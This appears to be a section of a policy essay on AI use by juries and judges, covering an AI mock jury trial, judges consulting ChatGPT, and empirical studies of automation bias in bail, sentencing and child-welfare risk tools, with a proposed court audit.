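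The University of North Carolina School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock robbery trial that the school held on October 24, 2025, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in place of human jurors. The fictional defendant, a Black 17-year-old, had allegedly stood behind a white student and stared at him while someone else demanded money. The defendant testified that he had known nothing about the robbery. Law students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant, and the models received their words as text.

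ChatGPT's first response favoured conviction, Claude's favoured acquittal and Grok's was undecided. After several rounds in which each model received the others' arguments, all three returned "not guilty" because the evidence did not prove that the defendant shared the robber's intent. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial and played the judge, had based it on a case he once defended, in which the judge convicted quickly and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

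The staged trial shows that current models can follow testimony, apply a legal test and change their answer in response to an argument. But one trial can't show whether the models avoided a biased judge's mistake or missed something a person would have noticed. Nobody outside the case knows whether the real teenager was guilty, and the judge heard real witnesses, while the models read law students' words. No human jury watched the staged version for comparison. The three verdicts were also not independent, because the models had exchanged arguments.

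Whoever chooses the AI model that a judge or juror consults could influence the verdict. In Harrington and Stillwell (2026), *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, human mock jurors rated how incriminating several pieces of evidence were on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then asked three 2025 models to give the ratings that people with the same backgrounds would give. On average, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 2.34 points below the human ratings, while Gemini 2.5's were 0.81 points above them. The human ratings are not necessarily correct, and newer models may do better, but these two models differed by about three points.

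Panellists at the North Carolina trial raised other doubts. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that models' answers had been undecided, with confidence of about 0.55. If that figure was a probability of guilt, the legal answer was clearly "not guilty". Human juries sometimes acquit someone because the case should never have come to court, and Eisha Jain, a law professor, doubted that the models would consider doing so. Kennedy pointed out that most defendants plead guilty and never get a jury, so the fair comparison may be between an AI trial and no trial. He still thinks that AI should not serve as a juror, because people want other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake.

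Researchers could learn more by running the same transcript many times with different models, changing only the defendant's race, and giving the transcript to human mock juries as well. They would also need some cases in which later evidence established the truth.

### The case for using AI openly

Judges and jurors already use AI models, and a ban may only lead them to hide it. The models could also help them make sense of weeks of technical testimony. If they consult a model on the record, others can see the question and the answer and point out errors in either.

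Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, used a chatbot in a 2024 concurring opinion to explore what a disputed contract term meant. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held, by two votes to one, that the evidence was insufficient to support the conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a car on a 98-degree day. One issue was how far the trial judge could rely on common knowledge. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, the majority and the dissent both used ChatGPT to support their arguments, and a third opinion discussed the benefits and risks of AI in courts. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025) notes that this was the first time the court had publicly discussed using AI tools in reaching a decision.

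In *Ross*, judges on opposite sides found support in the same chatbot. The case supports openness about AI use but gives little support for treating a chatbot as an authority. Asking "Is it dangerous to leave a dog in a hot car?" is different from asking "Does this evidence prove that this dog suffered?", and readers can notice this only if the judges disclose their questions. But disclosure in the final opinion comes too late for the parties to respond. The federal rule on judicial notice is a better model because it lets parties be heard when a judge accepts a fact without proof. A judge who wants to rely on an AI answer could likewise give both sides the prompt, the answer and the name of the model, and invite comments before deciding.

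When a judge has an AI model summarize the evidence or propose an outcome, that use deserves disclosure because the parties have no other way of finding out what the model left out or how its output influenced the judge. Judges may reply that they don't disclose every conversation with a law clerk. That is a reasonable argument for not disclosing clerical help, or legal research, where the parties can check the cited cases.

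The safest AI tool for jurors would be one that searches only the transcript and the exhibits. A juror could ask when the defendant's sister said she had seen him, and the tool would show her testimony word for word instead of summarising it. Both sides could test it before the trial. Someone would have to decide whether to keep a record of the searches, because a record would help an appeal court but would also reveal what the jurors had been discussing.

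Such a tool would not answer every question. When a juror in Michael Ward's trial asked what size the jeans were, a search of the evidence would have found nothing. A general chatbot might have guessed the size from the brand or a photograph, and nobody in court could have told the jury that the guess was wrong.

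## Checking whether decision-makers defer to the machine

A court can list the facts behind a score, ask judges for a provisional view and require reasons, and still not know whether its judges are deciding for themselves. Counting how often they follow the tool is not enough to show this, because a judge who follows it in 90% of cases may simply agree with it. Automation bias means following a machine when other available information shows it to be wrong, so a useful test has to look at the cases where the machine is wrong.

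### Why agreement proves little

Suppose judges decide 200 bail cases, and researchers somehow know whether release or detention was the right answer in each. A risk tool gives the right answer in 160 cases and the wrong one in 40. The table compares judges who work alone with judges who see the tool:

| | Judges alone | Judges with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in the 160 cases where the tool is right | 120 | 144 |
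| Right, in the 40 cases where the tool is wrong | 30 | 16 |
| Right overall | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) |
| Same answer as the tool | 130 (65%) | 168 (84%) |

The last row can be calculated from the others. There are only two possible answers, so when the tool is wrong, a judge who is also wrong has given the same answer as the tool. Judges alone agree with the tool in 120 + 10 = 130 cases, and judges who see its output agree in 144 + 24 = 168.

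In the 40 cases the tool got wrong, judges' errors rose from 10 to 24 when they saw its output. Neither overall accuracy nor the agreement rate reveals this increase. Accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, which on its own would make the tool look like a success. Judges agreed with the tool 84% of the time, which on its own might suggest blind obedience, although they would have agreed 65% of the time without seeing it.

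The tool helps on balance, since it prevents 24 errors and causes 14. But the judges are now right in 160 cases, as many as the tool would get right alone.

A more informative measure is how often judges switch to the tool's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Working alone, the judges were wrong in 40 cases where the tool was right, and they switched to its answer in 24 of these (60%). They were right in 30 cases where the tool was wrong, and they switched in 14 (47%). These are net figures, because a few decisions may have moved the other way. Ideal judges would switch in 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, while judges who always obeyed the tool would switch in 100% of both. Rates as close as 60% and 47% suggest that these judges can barely tell good advice from bad.

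A study that finds no effect on accuracy also hasn't ruled out automation bias, because corrected errors can offset new mistakes. If the tool had corrected only 14 errors instead of 24, the judges' accuracy would have stayed at 75%, even though they made the same 14 new mistakes.

### Two obstacles in court records

Real courts rarely learn whether a decision to detain or release someone was right, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Court records therefore contain some evidence of judges wrongly following an algorithm's recommendation to release, but almost none of judges wrongly following a recommendation to detain.

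A judge may have detained a man because the police report described a threat that was not among the tool's inputs. He was then riskier than released people with his score. If researchers assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, they will mistake the judge's sensible override for an error.

The other obstacle is that judges have aims besides prediction, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the "omitted payoff" problem. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully believe the score but think young people deserve less punishment. It would be unfair to count that sentence as a failed prediction and wrong to count it as evidence that the judge assessed the risk independently.

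### A randomised trial of a bail tool

A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided much of the first obstacle. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases people on a written promise to return.

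Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. These percentages come from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the tool recommended | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond, when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
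| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate when judges did see it.) Seeing the recommendation removed just under a fifth of the disagreements. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because increases for some people offset decreases for others. The tool's effect on individual decisions therefore doesn't show up in the overall rate.

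Random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes. According to Imai and colleagues' counts, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. Without the tool, 211 of them committed a new crime and 494 did not. With the tool, 202 did and 503 did not. Because the groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, they should have had about the same number of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nine more of those people got one when the judge saw the tool, so about nine fewer faced cash bail. The court can estimate this difference without knowing how many such people there were.

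Both changes favour the tool, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in either kind of error, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

They looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail. This is close to a direct test of deference, because it can show whether the recommendation led the judge to impose cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. Again they found no clear change. But each group had only about 340 such cases, and a simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of around seven percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate amount of harmful deference.

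In this county, following the tool more often would probably have made decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed alone. Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, they found the judge preferable as long as an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. They did not find the tool clearly preferable at any weight they tried.

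*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) reported in its final results that the tool affected some defendants more than others. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the judge did not see the tool, and 45% when the judge did. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool had a new crime on record before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Neither this rate nor missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness differed significantly between the groups.

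Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool did a poor job of sorting people by risk and that bail made little difference. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If so, one could hardly have told from crime rates whether the judge was right to follow the tool.

The fall from 58% to 45% is the best evidence in this trial that a score could change decisions without a visible benefit. It does not prove automation bias, because nobody checked whether the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments had given the judge good reason to reject the score in those cases.

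### What happens when judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines the opposite problem, that judges might follow an algorithm too little. It studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These judges are allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, which reduces the problem of mixed aims. They also receive cases more or less at random.

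Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or get arrested. Angelova and colleagues asked what that rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen the 80% with the lowest scores. If it would have been 16%, the judge's overrides increased misconduct. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict equally well. The researchers estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using the records of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

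Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

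The judges often overrode the algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply protect themselves by detaining everyone the algorithm flags. Fear of blame may still have influenced some of them. Albright cited harsher decisions that followed an unrelated defendant's arrest, but only the weaker judges reacted this way.

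But this method cannot detect automation bias. A judge who followed every recommendation would match the algorithm exactly, including its mistakes, and still look better than most colleagues. The study does show that a high override rate isn't proof of good independent judgment.

The judge did better than the tool in Dane County, while most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm. The studies involved different tools and courts, and they also compared them differently. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge, working alone, imposed it in 25%, so the tool did worse partly because it was harsher. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before making any comparisons.

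### Disagreeing about the sentence instead of the risk

Virginia's sentencing tool affects judges' decisions, though judges also have other aims. It recommends that some people convicted of nonviolent felonies avoid jail or prison if they score below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and just below that cutoff, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who received it were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

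The recommendation affected judges' decisions, as Albright found with lenient bail in Kentucky. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The tool changed who went to prison but did not lower the total number, and Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that it reduced reoffending.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. In simulations, if judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual relative rise was four points, because judges often departed from the tool when sentencing young people. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count many of those departures as errors.

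Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time. The effects faded much faster in Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

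### Judges who ignored the tool

Statistics like these can't show whether a judge considered a score and rejected it or never read it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that the state had introduced in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected a decision.

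After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the tool's risk score. Instead, a form that judges already received displayed "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was supposed to prompt judges to order a background report, but they already had settled habits about when to order one. Several did not know where on the form to look. One could not believe that the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

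Many of the judges had doubts about risk assessment. About half worried that it ignored the defendant's humanity, and one had "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But some who ignored this tool liked others, so Pruss argues that general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why judges ignored it. The tool was of little use to the judges, and the commission's training had collapsed in the first months of the pandemic.

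Pruss approached 86 judges to get 15 interviews, and people can be wrong about their own habits. But the commission's figures support the judges' accounts, because the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool arrived. Their behaviour shows that a court should find out whether anyone is reading the output before drawing conclusions from how little it changed decisions. It is not evidence that judges can resist an influential recommendation.

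### When a fault produced the wrong scores

The most direct field test of deference comes from child welfare. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends it for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. It flagged the highest-risk reports as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject one.

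Officials later discovered that a fault had fed the tool incorrect data, such as zeros where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, so they could identify the cases where the tool had been wrong without waiting for outcomes.

Workers did not follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Reports that deserved the flag were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

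Workers were much less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they treated these reports much like correctly scored ones. Even the 57% is hard to interpret, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had no group of similar reports from the same period without a displayed score. If workers would have investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged reports without the flag, the mistake did no harm. If they would have investigated only 40%, it caused considerable unnecessary intrusion into families' lives.

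The workers also had advantages that a judge may lack. They could look up the original records, which still showed the correct family history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting its mistakes. A tool can also be wrong when its data are correct. Someone reading the file can notice a missing report of neglect, but can't tell from it that a correctly calculated score will turn out to be a bad prediction.

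Something similar happened in Maryland courts, where judges received the miscalculated sentencing recommendations that Albright mentioned. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly high. Although people rather than software did the arithmetic, this is among the clearest evidence that judges can follow a wrong recommendation even when they could have checked the calculation.

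### Reliance in the laboratory

Experimenters can compare a person's answer before and after advice, which court records rarely make possible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the 2019 bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the machine's prediction.

The rate at which people change their answers when they disagree with the machine is a much better measure of reliance than the rate among all cases, because people have no reason to change an answer that the machine shares. Seven changes in 100 cases is a rate of only 7%, but if people and the machine already agreed in 70 of those cases (an invented figure), people gave way in 23% of the 30 cases where they disagreed.

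In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk estimates made more accurate predictions than people who did not. They still did worse than the algorithm, which they could have matched by copying every estimate, so on average they relied on it too little. They could still have copied it in some cases where they should not have, as the judges in the 200-case example did.

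These results look very different from those of the experiment on guilt by Agudo and colleagues, in which a wrong AI rating led many people to abandon a correct reading of the witness statements. One likely reason is that Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the AI contradict clear evidence and reported those cases separately. The bail experiments mostly reported averages over all cases, and nobody could know the right answer at the time of the decision.

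### Whether courts have a problem with automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges over-rely on risk tools, and they add that the declining use of the tool in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. The evidence supports them for the average decision by an American bail or sentencing judge. Judges in one city overrode more than half of the detention recommendations, and judges in Pennsylvania ignored a tool almost completely.

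In the Wisconsin trial, the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. Unless other decisions moved away from the tool, seeing it changed about six decisions in every 100, so it could have made at most about six worse.

But that ceiling is an average over all cases, and automation bias concerns only the cases in which the tool errs. If the tool errs in 20 of every 100 cases and all six changes fall among those 20, then seeing the tool's output led the judge to accept 30% of its errors. Nothing in the trial suggests that the changes were concentrated this way, and the separate results for cash bail recommendations count somewhat against it. Still, a small average effect cannot establish whether judges defer to the tool when it errs. To establish that, a study has to report results separately for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, and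 include enough of the latter.

The few studies that come close to this have mixed results. Child welfare workers caught many wrong scores, Maryland's judges accepted some wrong recommendations, and the Wisconsin judge's errors did not clearly change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are therefore right that nobody has demonstrated widespread over-reliance among judges, though it is still reasonable to fear it. They acknowledge that good studies have covered only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and say that more research should follow judges over time.

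The reassuring conclusion of the bail studies is a much weaker guide to juries. A bail judge forecasts what someone will do, whereas a juror in the blurred-image case has to decide whether two pictures show the same man, a question that already has an answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias has looked at questions like the juror's, such as what is wrong with an aircraft or a patient. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly looked at forecasts. The bail studies therefore involve the kind of task in which people tend to resist advice from machines.

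Jurors are also less equipped than judges to resist a tool's influence. A judge has usually made hundreds of bail decisions and may have seen the tool fail, while a juror has probably never compared faces for a court and never learns whether the software was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that accountability reduces automation bias, but jurors don't have to explain their verdicts.

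Jurors have some protection that a bail judge lacks, because they hear a lawyer attack the evidence and must persuade one another. In the experiments on DNA, people often gave strong evidence too little weight. The experiment with bullet-matching software found no effect on verdicts, but the software's results never conflicted with the human examiner's. It is still unknown whether jurors defer to software when it is wrong, and studies of bail judges cannot settle that question.

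### An audit a court could run

With modest planning, a court could check whether its own judges defer to the machine. The audit below is for a bail court whose tool recommends release or detention.

1. **Check that judges see the output.** The case system should record whether the judge opened the report. If most judges never do, as in Pennsylvania, the court has a different problem to solve.

2. **Withhold the output in some cases at random.** Staff calculate the score every time but release it only for, say, even-numbered cases. The judge decides every case either way. Comparing judges before and after the tool arrives is a poor substitute, because crime, laws and caseloads change too.

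3. **Count outcomes separately for each recommendation.** This shows whether the changes happened in the right places.

4. **Look for wrong inputs.** Staff recalculate a random sample of scores from the original records. When they find an error, they tell the parties at once, and the auditor notes whether the judge's decision fitted the wrong score or the correct one.

5. **Test judges on fictional files.** A training session can include a file in which the score counts another person's convictions. It harms nobody, and the trainers know the right answer.

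The third step needs an example. Suppose the tool recommends detention 1,000 times in each group, with these invented results:

| | Judge does not see the recommendation | Judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no arrest before trial | 420 | 350 |
| Released, arrested before trial | 180 | 150 |
| Detained | 400 | 500 |

Seeing the recommendation led judges to detain 100 more people. Because assignment was random, each group should have contained about the same number of people who would have avoided arrest if released. Judges released 70 fewer of these people when they saw the recommendation, so about 70 of the extra 100 detainees would have avoided arrest and about 30 would have been arrested.

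The arrest rate among people released without the tool was also 30%. Judges had therefore deferred to the tool without picking out the riskier defendants among those they would otherwise have released. The court would then know that deferring meant detaining 70 people to prevent 30 arrests, though whether that is acceptable is a question of values. It should do the same calculation for release recommendations, where the danger is that judges overlook a threat because the tool did not flag it.

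The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 42% to 35% in the share of people released without an arrest, a court would need about 750 detention recommendations in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,100. The Wisconsin data contained around 340. A small county would have to combine its records with those of other courts that use the same tool.

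If judges write down a provisional view before seeing the score, the auditor can learn more from fewer cases. For each judge, the auditor counts how often the score conflicted with that view and how often the judge then deferred to the score. A judge who defers in 80% of those conflicts deserves a closer look, especially if the written reasons mention only the score. That rate alone doesn't prove a fault, because the tool might be very good.

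Courts should be careful with figures for individual judges. Pruss describes earlier research in which police officers and legal professionals resisted algorithms that could also monitor their work. Publishing a ranking of judges could also have the opposite effect, pushing them to follow the tool because disagreeing with it would look bad. It would be safer to give judges their own results in confidence and publish only court-wide totals.

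The court should audit more than once, because the effects in Texas disappeared within two months and use in Virginia declined over a longer period. It should repeat the audit after every major update to the tool, and report separately on judges who have never worked without the tool.

These checks won't work for juries in real trials, because a court can't hide admitted evidence from half of the jurors and generally can't ask them how they reached a verdict. Researchers could instead run mock trials using pictures of people whose identities they know. Some mock jurors would see a correct software match, some a false match and some no software result, and all would hear the same alibi witness. The difference between the conviction rate after a false match and the rate without a software result would measure how many verdicts the software's mistake had changed.
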